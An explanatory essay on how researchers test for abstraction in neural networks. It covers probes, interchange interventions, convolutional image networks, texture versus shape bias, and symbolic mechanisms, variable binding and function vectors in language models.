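The paper's experiments show how this happens with probes. One set of probes was trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and did far better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers gave BERT random weights 100 times and trained new probes each time, the original probes did not score significantly better than the new ones at any layer. A random network still gives different words different activations, so the probe itself can learn that "awful" tends to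 appear in bad reviews. When probes were trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, only those using the trained model's middle layers beat the probes trained on the random versions.

The comparison amounts to a simple statistical test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

Twenty random networks are enough to bring p just below the customary 0.05. Which parts to randomise depends on the question. In a test on place names, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model starts with for each token, and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers did somewhat better. If the researchers had compared the probe with guesswork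 instead, they would have credited the layers with knowledge that was mostly in the embeddings.

### Guarding against an empty match

Allowing only simple maps is the obvious remedy for the non-linear representation dilemma, and one experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports it. They trained some networks to solve a logical task with the recipe "(p and q) or (q and r)" and others with the equivalent recipe "q and (p or r)", so they knew which recipe was correct for each network. With linear maps, the correct recipe had a perfect IIA in the layer that held its steps, while the wrong one reached only about 75 per cent in one case and 65 per cent in the other. With flexible maps, both recipes scored almost perfectly, so IIA did not reveal which one the network used.

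Even linear maps can produce an empty match, however. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe maps that connect two unrelated directions, one that merely registers something about the input and one that controls the output. The trick is easy to reproduce in an adding network. Suppose the last layer has two units. One holds a + b but has no outgoing weights, and the other holds the finished total, which becomes the output. Their values are (3, 6) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (9, 15) on the source input (4, 5, 6). Now redescribe the layer with two new variables:

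z₁ = first unit

z₂ = second unit − first unit

This map is linear and reversible. Swapping z₁ changes it from 3 to 9 and leaves z₂ at 3, so when we convert back, the second unit becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The network then outputs 12, as it should if it used a + b. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100 per cent even though the network never uses this variable.

In this case, overwriting the first unit alone easily exposes the parasite, because it changes nothing. Requiring a strict rotation would also rule out this map, though *Parasite Features* argues that rotations are not safe in general. It also reports parasite features in trained language models, on two-digit addition and matching verbs to their subjects, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Directions in a real model are rarely completely idle, so it is harder to tell when two of them are unrelated.

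Testing on new inputs seems to be a better safeguard against flexible maps. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new, but many of the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, even their most flexible maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, flexible maps still matched perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had presumably learned what to do with particular names, whereas the trained model handled new names the same way as old ones. New inputs would not expose the parasite in the adding network, though, because that map works for any numbers.

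Researchers can also write down rival explanations in advance and choose interventions whose results would differ depending on which is right, just as the source (7, 5, 4) distinguishes between the possible sums. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input x, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B leaves every answer correct, which suggests that the network uses only A, but switching off A suggests the same about B. Interchange interventions rule out both explanations. When x = 0, copying in the value of A from a run where x = 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, which would not happen if the network used only B. The same experiment on B rules out the claim that it uses only A, so the remaining explanation is that it uses both.

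*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tests 64 candidate explanations of networks that read handwritten digits. In the ordinary images, the colour of the ink always points to the right answer, so a network can rely on it instead of the digits' shapes. Every network got at least 97.6 per cent of new images of this kind right, and those that relied on colour got 100 per cent, so accuracy could not show which feature a network used. The paper proves that anyone who only observes such networks, for however long, will report an explanation that wrongly predicts the results of at least 36 per cent of the interventions for some network that fits the observations. Interventions can narrow down the 64 candidates until those left all make the same, correct predictions. This works only if the true explanation is among the candidates, which nobody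 can be sure of for a large language model.

### What a positive result licenses

Suppose a researcher finds a + b in a network with a linear map, fails to find it in random copies of the network, confirms it on numbers not used in the search, and shows that a + c and b + c do worse. The researcher can then reasonably say that the network uses something that plays the role of a + b over the range of inputs tested. A high cross-condition generalisation score could not show that the network uses it.

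The swaps also help test the other conditions for a genuine abstraction. Source inputs that begin (4, 5) and (3, 6) should have the same effect, since both make S equal to 9. If they do, later steps do not depend on which pair produced the sum, which is the form of collapse that Berkeley could accept. Each swap is also a modest test of recombination, because it combines a sum from one input with a c from another.

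The claim should not go beyond what the experiment tested, because an untested algorithm might fit equally well, and the network may have other mechanisms that produce the same answer. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the network may store the variable in a form that a linear map can't recover.

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a positive result is worth having because it should help to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. For example, a child who solves the hierarchical equality task by comparing two judgements of sameness should also solve it when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. They cite research on language models in which locating causal variables with linear maps helped to predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task. One such task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version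 gives the price in Turkish lira.

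## How image networks abstract from appearances

Pixel by pixel, a photograph of a chair from the front may have less in common with a photograph of the same chair from behind than with one of a small table. An image network must still label both views "chair". In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that convolutional networks do this through what he calls transformational abstraction. They convert an image into a series of formats, each less affected than the last by "nuisance variation", meaning differences such as position, size and angle that don't change what the object is. The conversion repeats a few simple steps.

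### One edge in two places

In the rows below, 0 is a dark pixel and 1 is a bright one. The rows 0 0 1 1 1 and 0 1 1 1 1 each contain one edge where dark changes to bright, but the edge is one pixel further left in the second row.

The filter [−1, +1] covers two neighbouring pixels at a time. It multiplies the left pixel by −1 and the right pixel by +1 and adds the results, so it gives 1 where dark changes to bright and 0 where nothing changes. Sliding it along five pixels produces four responses.

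The network then applies a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU function. A change from bright to dark produces −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so only changes from dark to bright produce a response. In later layers, the nonlinearity also helps combine evidence. If a and b are the responses to two edges that meet at a corner, a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 0 when only one edge is present and 1 when both are.

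Pooling then keeps the larger of the first two responses and the larger of the last two:

| Row of pixels | After the filter and ReLU | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |

The responses to the first two rows differ before pooling but are identical after it, so later layers cannot distinguish the two edge positions. This tolerance is limited. The edge in the third row is only one pixel to the right of the edge in the first, but it falls in the next pair, which changes the pooled result. Pooling the two remaining numbers would give 1 for every row, so tolerance grows as the steps repeat.

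The thin line in the fourth row gives the same result as the broad block in the first row, although the difference between them might matter. Networks keep such differences by using many filters side by side. The reverse filter, [+1, −1], responds to the right-hand edge of the thin line but has no such response to the block.

Filters in the next layer take the pooled responses of all these filters as input, so they can respond to angles made of edges. Later layers can respond to shapes made of angles, and still later ones to whole objects. Pooling can also combine filters for edges at different orientations, so that its output indicates an edge near a given location, whatever its orientation.

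The design comes from biology. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described some cells in the cat's visual cortex that responded to an edge in one place and others that responded to it across a range of places. Later work confirmed these two patterns of firing but not the wiring Hubel and Wiesel proposed to explain them, so Buckner claims only a generic resemblance between the networks and the brain.

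Training determines the filters, but engineers build in the pooling. Buckner notes that researchers disagree about whether taking the maximum is necessary, and he bases his account on a more general pattern, in which linear steps that detect features alternate with nonlinear steps that tolerate variation. This general account has held up better because vision transformers can recognise objects without max-pooling. They cut a picture into patches and pass information between them through attention heads.

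### A region instead of a picture

Berkeley doubted that anyone could think of a triangle of no particular kind, and Buckner agrees that nobody can picture one. On his account, the general idea is a region of activation space, in which every image of a triangle corresponds to a point. In the first layers, these points are mixed with the points for squares, because a large triangle can share more pixels with a large square than with a small triangle. The neuroscientists James DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust compare the categories to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer partly unfolds the ball, until a flat boundary can separate the triangles from the squares. Locke's remark that the general idea is "all and none of these at once" is then coherent, because each point in the triangle region comes from a triangle with particular angles, but the region as a whole has no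 particular angles.

Berkeley's other answer was that we attend only to a triangle's lines and angles. Buckner replies that this assumes we can already pick out lines and angles. For a system that begins with light on a retina or a grid of pixels, a line is itself an abstraction, because lines differ in length, position and contrast.

Buckner also tries to rescue the positive half of Berkeley's theory, that we reason with a particular example standing for all the others. David Hume, who held a similar view, could not explain how the mind finds suitable examples and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Buckner suggests that a mind could produce them by running the transformations backwards, from a point in the chair region to a picture of a chair in a particular pose. Networks have generated pictures of new chairs from many angles. But max-pooling can't simply be reversed,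 because more than one row could have produced the pooled result 1 0. Engineers have to add assumptions about what is likely, or train extra layers to fill in the detail. Buckner acknowledges this, though it weakens his claim that recognition and imagination are two sides of one process, since part of the reverse process is learned separately.

He therefore defines one format as more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it is more tolerant of the variation that a system must overcome to succeed at them. Abstractness then depends on the task. For example, a format that discards position is more abstract for naming a chair but useless for sitting on one, because sitting requires knowing where the chair is.

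The definition doesn't explain why training finds transformations that work on new pictures. The labels determine which similarities count, so Lopes's regress argument fails here, but a network could also fit the labels by memorising the training pictures. In their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Rushing and Herrmann (2025) find the same gap in Buckner's later book. They admire the book but point out that it barely discusses statistical learning theory, the standard account of when learning from examples succeeds.

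### From curves to Spider-Man

Researchers have found roughly the hierarchy that Buckner describes. Much of the early work was on Inception v1, an image classifier from 2014. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described units in its early layers that each responded to curves at one orientation. They later wrote the weights of such a curve detector by hand, using only what they had learned about how the trained detectors worked. Deeper in the network, some units responded to dogs' heads facing left and others to dogs' heads facing right, and units in the next layers responded to both. These later units combined alternatives as pooling does, but the network had learned which alternatives to combine.

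Other units depend on how parts are arranged. A car detector in the same network used detectors for windows and wheels, and responded most when the windows were above the wheels. If the network had only pooled these features over the whole picture, it could not have distinguished a car from a pile of car parts.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. OpenAI researchers found single neurons in it that responded to one subject in very different forms. The best-known example responded to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character, and the written word "spider". The photographs and drawings have some visible structure in common, but they don't look like the word. The link to the word must therefore come from the captions, and it goes beyond visual abstraction as defined here.

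That link also led CLIP to misclassify an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the fruit. Its representation had left out the difference between a thing and its name. This would be harmless in a system for finding pictures related to a topic, but it is an error in one meant to identify objects.

### Neurons with several jobs

Some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One in Inception v1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons behave this way. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

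Cammarata, who helped to establish that view, now rejects it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He also reinterprets a circuit he found with Olah in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had assumed the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover, but he says nothing in the later layers reads that combination.

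Cammarata's other evidence comes from improved versions of the old network, which he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. His figure of 99 to 100 per cent interpretable neurons in the last layer comes from these networks. Under the superposition hypothesis, neurons in the smallest networks should have mixed unrelated things the most. Cammarata reports that they covered broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had several for particular kinds of car.

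He extends the argument to language models. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to both better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one function.

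He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's subject branches into related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This example explains how the mixture arose, but it doesn't show that the result is a single abstraction. Each step joins neighbours, and a chain of neighbours can connect two things that have nothing in common. The V-shape explanation is stronger because it makes a testable prediction. A plain V should activate the neuron, and a cat's face at an angle that hides the V should not. Without such a test, "V shape" could be a description fitted to the mixture afterwards, like "fly or bee" for the frog.

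Others in the field were less impressed. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University says the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a short description of each neuron does not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata says it is still unclear how much combinations matter.

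A more detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tests the companion paper on language models. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the most active 7.8 per cent of the neurons they studied in one model, and its loss rose by 2.9 per cent. The reply measures how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results suggest that a complete explanation of one predicted word would have to cover more neurons as models grow, however legible each neuron is. They don't address the 90 per cent claim, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

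### Texture and shape

A unit that reliably indicates "cat" may respond to a cat's shape or only to the texture of its fur. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When the answer named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

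Style transfer, the technique Geirhos's team used to make the pictures, helps to explain how a network can recognise objects by texture. As Buckner describes it, engineers take a network trained to recognise objects and record which of its filters tend to respond together in a painting. These correlations leave out where in the painting each response occurred. The engineers then adjust a photograph until its correlations match the painting's, while its deep-layer activations still match the original photograph's. The result might be a familiar row of buildings in the style of Van Gogh. The correlations capture something much like texture, meaning local patterns without their arrangement. In ordinary photographs, such patterns are often enough to identify the animal, so training doesn't force a network to use the outline.

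Training can change a network's preference for texture without changing its architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to give ResNet-50's training photographs the textures of random paintings, its share of shape choices rose to about 81 per cent. In 2023 a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached 87 per cent. The general claim that image networks rely on texture rather than shape is therefore out of date. Still, the 2019 network had scored well on ordinary photographs for years before anyone knew whether it was using texture or shape, because cat shapes nearly always come with cat fur.

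Buckner cites other research in which networks, like children, grouped objects by shape rather than colour. This is compatible with a bias towards texture, since a network can prefer texture to shape and shape to colour.

### The same picture from different internals

Researchers can tell the two sorts of network apart by how they respond to conflicting pictures, but some internal differences never show up in the output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour.

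A one-dimensional version shows how two networks can draw the same picture in different ways. Suppose the picture is a strip that is dark in the middle and brightens equally towards both ends, so that the brightness at position x, from −1 to 1, is |x|. One network computes the distance from the middle once and uses it for both sides:

brightness = w × |x|, with w = 1.

Another handles each side separately:

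brightness = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1.

Both networks produce the same symmetrical strip. But doubling w brightens both ends, while doubling a brightens only the right. At x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, the first network then gives 1 and 1, and the second gives 1 and 0.5. Only the first network represented the symmetry in a single parameter.

Kumar and colleagues would call the second network fractured, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces. They call a representation entangled when things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the foliage behind them. They compare a representation with both faults to copied-and-pasted spaghetti code. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has neither fault and which they compare to clean modular software.

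Their main comparison is between two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. The other learned to draw the skull by gradient descent. Every hidden unit has a response at every pixel, so the team could display each unit's responses as a picture too. The evolved network was close to the unified ideal, while the trained one was disorganised. Changing the weights also varied the concepts behind the picture far better in the more orderly networks.

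This is a counterexample to the idea that correct behaviour guarantees good internal organisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation as one where representations are equivalent under observation but not under intervention. The example does not show how common the problem is in large networks. The skull networks map coordinates to colours, so they never have to recognise anything from a new angle, and Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain. They suspect the problem comes from training towards a single fixed objective rather than from gradient descent as such. Picbreeder's skull, by contrast, descended from a long line of other pictures.

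*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports contrary evidence from small transformers trained by ordinary gradient descent to predict sequences that combined five independent sources. In one experiment, a joint representation of all five would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in only 10. The transformers favoured the factored form. Predicting many sequences from independent sources may encourage a network to represent the sources separately, while drawing one skull may not. But these sequences are synthetic, and factors in real photographs are seldom so independent.

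*Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the skull experiments, proposes training with a second loss that uses an autoencoder to encourage regular internal patterns like Picbreeder's. If this produced orderly networks, it would show that gradient descent can reach them without Picbreeder's evolutionary history.

### Implicit and explicit abstraction

A network can also represent a general property without a part devoted to it. A perceptual state abstracts implicitly if the general property merely follows from something more specific that the state represents. It abstracts explicitly if some part of the state stands for the general property alone. For example, a state that lists three corners, at (2, 1), (5, 1) and (3, 4), represents a triangle implicitly, because any three corners that don't lie on one line make a triangle. Adding a unit that is 1 for triangles and 0 for other shapes makes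 the representation explicit. In the pixel rows, the filter responses 0 1 0 0 represent implicitly that there is an edge somewhere in the left half, while the pooled 1 represents this explicitly.

Degrading specific information and checking whether general information survives is a weak test of whether the general information is represented explicitly. General information often does survive. For example, people can often tell that there is a face at the edge of their vision without being able to tell whose it is. But this can happen without an explicit representation, since small errors in the positions of three corners don't change the number of corners. A probe's success is no better as evidence, because a flexible probe can work out the general property from the specific ones.

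An interchange intervention is a stricter test. Copying the triangle unit's activation from a run on a triangle into a run on a square should make later layers treat the square as a triangle, without changing its size or position. If the network represented the triangle only as a list of corners, copying "triangle" would also mean copying that particular triangle.

Implicit abstraction may be enough for some purposes. Berkeley's geometer needs only one diagram and a proof that doesn't depend on its particular angles. But a system with only implicit abstractions has to derive the general property again each time it uses it, and if it does so separately in different places, it will closely resemble Kumar's fractured networks.

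### Applying the four conditions

Image networks collapse some differences, but fewer than the pooling example suggests. Buckner reports that information about an object's position, size and pose is most accessible in the deepest layers of trained networks, even though pooling is supposed to remove it. One reason it survives is that pooled responses from different places still differ, as the third pixel row showed. The activations retain these details even though the label does not depend on them, so the networks fit Berkeley's version of the condition better than Locke's.

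Image networks also fail to ignore some differences that are irrelevant to people. An adversarial example is a picture with a small amount of carefully chosen noise, almost invisible to a person, that makes a network confidently give the wrong label. The same noise often fools networks with other designs and training data. Buckner argues that such pictures don't arise naturally and may fall outside what his account has to explain. This is a fair defence of the networks as models of animal vision, but a weaker defence of their abstractions, because a network that stops recognising a chair when this noise is added has not learned to ignore everything that is irrelevant to being a chair.

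There is good evidence for reach within natural photographs. By 2018 several networks could find chairs in cluttered scenes with an accuracy of 50 to 70 per cent, and chairs were the hardest of the 20 categories tested. CLIP's neurons have a wider reach, since they also respond to drawings. Buckner sees reach beyond vision in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. When it chose moves with only a convolutional network, without searching ahead, it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games each turn. But AlphaGo's network learned from Go positions, so this shows that one method of abstraction works in several domains, not that a learned abstraction transferred from one to another.

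A classifier computes its label from its last layer, but the texture results showed that the property it uses there may not be the one a researcher describes. The hand-written curve detector and the claim that no later layer extracts car information from the dog neurons are both attempts to identify what a network uses by tracing connections rather than by looking at what makes a unit respond. Most category neurons in large image networks have not been explained in comparable detail.

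The evidence is most mixed on recombination. Style transfer combines the objects in one picture with the style of another, but a procedure outside the network does the combining. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tests whether networks reuse what they have learned, using computer-generated scenes in which properties such as shape and colour vary separately. It compares networks that do equally well on their original task, then gives them new rules to learn. It does not assume that a representation that works for the original task will also work for the new rules.

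Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison between networks and living things in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*. They gave three tasks to over 200 pretrained networks, macaques, American children and adults, and Tsimane people from Bolivia. In each task, the subject sees a sample and chooses the item that matches it. The first task depended on visual and semantic similarity, the second on the regularity of shapes, and the third on relations between items. As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both the networks and the macaques moved further from those of human adults.

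Li and colleagues suggest that networks which fail to behave like people may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution, but two systems can both depart from adult behaviour for unrelated reasons. The differences among the networks are more informative. How closely a network matched people depended on its architecture, size and training, and on whether it had learned from language as well as images. The networks' internal patterns of similarity also shared some structure with those of every human group, even though their choices differed from people's. Perhaps the networks represented the items much as people do but made mistakes when comparing them, which would make the failure procedural rather than visual.

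## How language models represent rules apart from their contents

Procedural abstraction requires an operation that works whatever the items are. For example, someone who hears "wug dax wug" and then "blick fep" will probably guess that "blick" comes next, although none of these are real words. The third item repeats the first, a pattern researchers write as ABA. In an ABB pattern, such as "wug dax dax", the third item repeats the second.

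A system that can follow the ABA rule with any words needs variables, which are placeholders such as A and B that can stand for anything. It also needs binding, which tracks what each placeholder currently stands for. In the second sequence, A is "blick" and B is "fep". The system then needs an operation on the placeholders, "put A third", which stays the same when the words change. Finally, it has to turn A back into "blick", which programmers call dereferencing.

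In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Marcus and others have argued that this sort of abstraction depends on innate mechanisms for handling symbols. Transformers have no obvious built-in mechanisms of that kind, so if they follow such rules, they must have learned something equivalent during training.

### The same grammar with new words

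An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, looked for learned rules without examining the network's internals. They reasoned that a rule, unlike a pattern tied to particular words, should still apply when the words change.

They had two older language models, T5-Base and GPT2-Medium, translate English-like sentences into a logical notation. Some test sentences nested clauses up to 12 deep, although the training sentences nested them at most twice. In the main experiment, the models first learned another translation task that had the same grammar but different words. In a contrast experiment, the first task used those same different words, but its notation followed a different grammar. The table gives the percentage of test sentences that each model translated exactly:

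| What the model learned first | T5-Base | GPT2-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| No other translation task | 18.7 | 8.0 |
| Same grammar, different words | 71.9 | 47.9 |
| Different grammar, different words | 16.0 | 8.1 |

The last row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra practice at translating artificial sentences would have helped. An and colleagues also found that the models memorised before they abstracted, and that what they had learned about the grammar was mostly in a few attention heads in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the learning transferred, but a transfer score can't show what carried over. It might have been variables for nouns and verbs, or something cruder about the order of parts in the notation.

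### From words to variables and back

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, applies the ABA and ABB rules. Each prompt contained two complete examples of one rule and the first two items of a third. The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. It completed 95 per cent of the prompts correctly. Yang and colleagues propose that it works in three stages, each with its own set of attention heads.

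In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into variables. An attention head can pass on information other than the token itself. In "cat dog cat", these heads match the second "cat" with the first and pass on roughly "same as the first place in this example". In "dog cat cat", they pass on "same as the second place". These two labels serve as the variables A and B.

In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue a repeated string of labels, much as ordinary induction heads continue a repeated string of words. If both complete examples ended in A, the symbolic heads predict that the third will too.

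In later layers, retrieval heads turn the predicted label back into a word. If the label is A and the incomplete example is "oak fig", they copy "oak", the word in A's place, to the output.

The main evidence comes from interventions that copy activations from one prompt into another. Ordinary words make the design easier to follow:

| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat dog cat, sun hat sun, oak fig … | ABA | oak |
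| dog cat cat, hat sun sun, fig oak … | ABB | oak |

The two prompts have the same final word in each complete example and the same correct answer. Suppose a researcher copies the activations at those final words from the second prompt into the first. If the activations encode only the words, the model's answer should not change. If they encode the label B, the model should now continue "oak fig" with "fig", which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

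Yang and colleagues measured how far each swap moved the model's preference towards the predicted word. For example, if the model had scored "oak" 3 points above "fig" and the swap put "fig" 2 points ahead, the effect would be 5. In early layers, the effect was concentrated at the last word of each complete example. In middle layers, it was concentrated at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

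To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and changed only the order of the last two words, from "oak fig" to "fig oak". The answer to both prompts is A, so copying a label from one prompt to the other would have no effect, but copying a word would. The effect of copying a word appeared at the end of the prompt in later layers.

When Yang and colleagues then switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to cause the same drop.

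The labels still carry some content. The outputs of the first two types of head mostly resembled each other when the variable was the same, but they also kept some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as approximate, and suggest that this leftover information might explain why a statement's plausibility can affect a model's logical reasoning.

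Another limit is that with only two rules, "the last word is an A" and "the rule is ABA" carry the same information, so the heads might label the whole example rather than a word in it. Either label would be independent of the specific words, as procedural abstraction requires, but only a label on a word would be a variable in the programmer's sense. Tests with longer patterns and more rules could show which label the heads use.

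### What leads a network to form variables

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on ABA and ABB. These networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the later stages. They kept the two words of the incomplete example in separate regions of activation space, one for A and one for B. Under one rule but not the other, successive layers rotated these regions so that the correct word ended up where the output layer would read it. The small networks and Llama3-70B seem to infer the rule in a similar way but apply it differently.

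Li and Webb measured how much a network relied on the labels by taking the activation at the last word of the example, subtracting the average activation for A and adding the average for B, or the reverse. They then calculated the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the network gave the answer that the other rule requires. It rose from near zero with 200 training examples to 100 per cent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5 per cent when the network had two rules to learn and 95 per cent when it had ten.

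In the most telling experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to the A role during training and others to the B role. When they restricted every word, a network could recognise an ABA example from its last word alone, without checking whether that word repeated the first. Networks trained with this shortcut available were still nearly perfectly accurate on new prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero, compared with 98 per cent when no words were restricted. With a small vocabulary, these networks also failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles.

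Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not the transformer's design, is the main cause of symbol-like mechanisms. A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention heads, reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, which is strong evidence that attention isn't necessary for the ABA rule. The perceptron took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for a transformer. Nobody yet knows how it implements the rule, and results from small networks trained on one task may not apply to large models.

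### Which value belongs to which name

An ABA prompt requires only two bindings at a time, but most text requires more. Suppose box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C some cherries, and a model has to give the colour of the fruit in box B. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common finding that language models represent box B as the second box, whatever it is called, and use that position to find the second fruit. This position serves as a variable because it doesn't depend on what is in the boxes.

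Longer passages give each entity several properties. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes that models represent these in something like a spreadsheet, with one index for the entity and another for the relation. To answer where a brush was designed, the model looks up the cell for the second entity and the second relation, and finds "France". Linear probes can read both indices from the activations, and adding a fixed vector can transfer the scheme from one passage to another.

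Binding in language models has limits that variables in a computer program don't have. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of pairs, then some distracting text, then a question about one pair. Their measure of capacity is the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as

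capacity ∝ (number of parameters)^0.82,

so a model ten times larger could hold between six and seven times as many pairs.

Size explains only part of how many pairs a model can recall. In a broader comparison, Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters recalled between three and six pairs, while the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion recalled 24, the most the test could measure. The difference seems related to how developers trained the models. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested only recall, not whether a model can update a binding when something changes, and the largest current models may hold far more pairs. The results still matter for judging procedures, because a model that has the right operation will give wrong answers if it loses track of the values.

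### Moving an operation between prompts

If a model represents an operation separately from its inputs, a researcher should be able to take the operation from one prompt and use it in another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* with over 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, a country's capital or the French translation of an English word.

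They first ran a model on prompts that demonstrated a task with pairs such as "hot: cold", and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so the pairs no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its recorded average. A few heads did the most to bring back the correct answer. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

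Adding this vector to the activations about a third of the way through a model makes the model perform the task without any examples. On six representative tasks, accuracy with no examples rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only words the model got right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but did so 67.7 per cent of the time with the antonym vector added. The vector for translating into French sometimes made GPT-J translate the whole sentence, so the vector captured more than the word-by-word task in the examples.

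Todd and colleagues also tried to combine operations. Given a list of countries, a model might copy the first one, copy the last one or name the first one's capital. They built a vector for naming the last one's capital by arithmetic:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy.

In GPT-J, this vector produced the right capital 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the model was given ten examples of the task instead. For translating the last word in a list into French, the figures were 6 per cent with a vector and 45 per cent with examples. Operations can therefore be recombined in this way, but not reliably.

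Function vectors may also be part of the mechanism for ABA. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that mattered most for symbolic induction were nearly the same as those that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.82) but had little in common with ordinary induction heads (0.13).

More detailed evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The company's researchers traced how it completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the operation (opposite), the operand (small) and the language, and replaced each in turn:

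| What the researchers replaced | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| "Opposite" features with "synonym" features | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" features with "hot" features | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Features for the prompt's language with those for another | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

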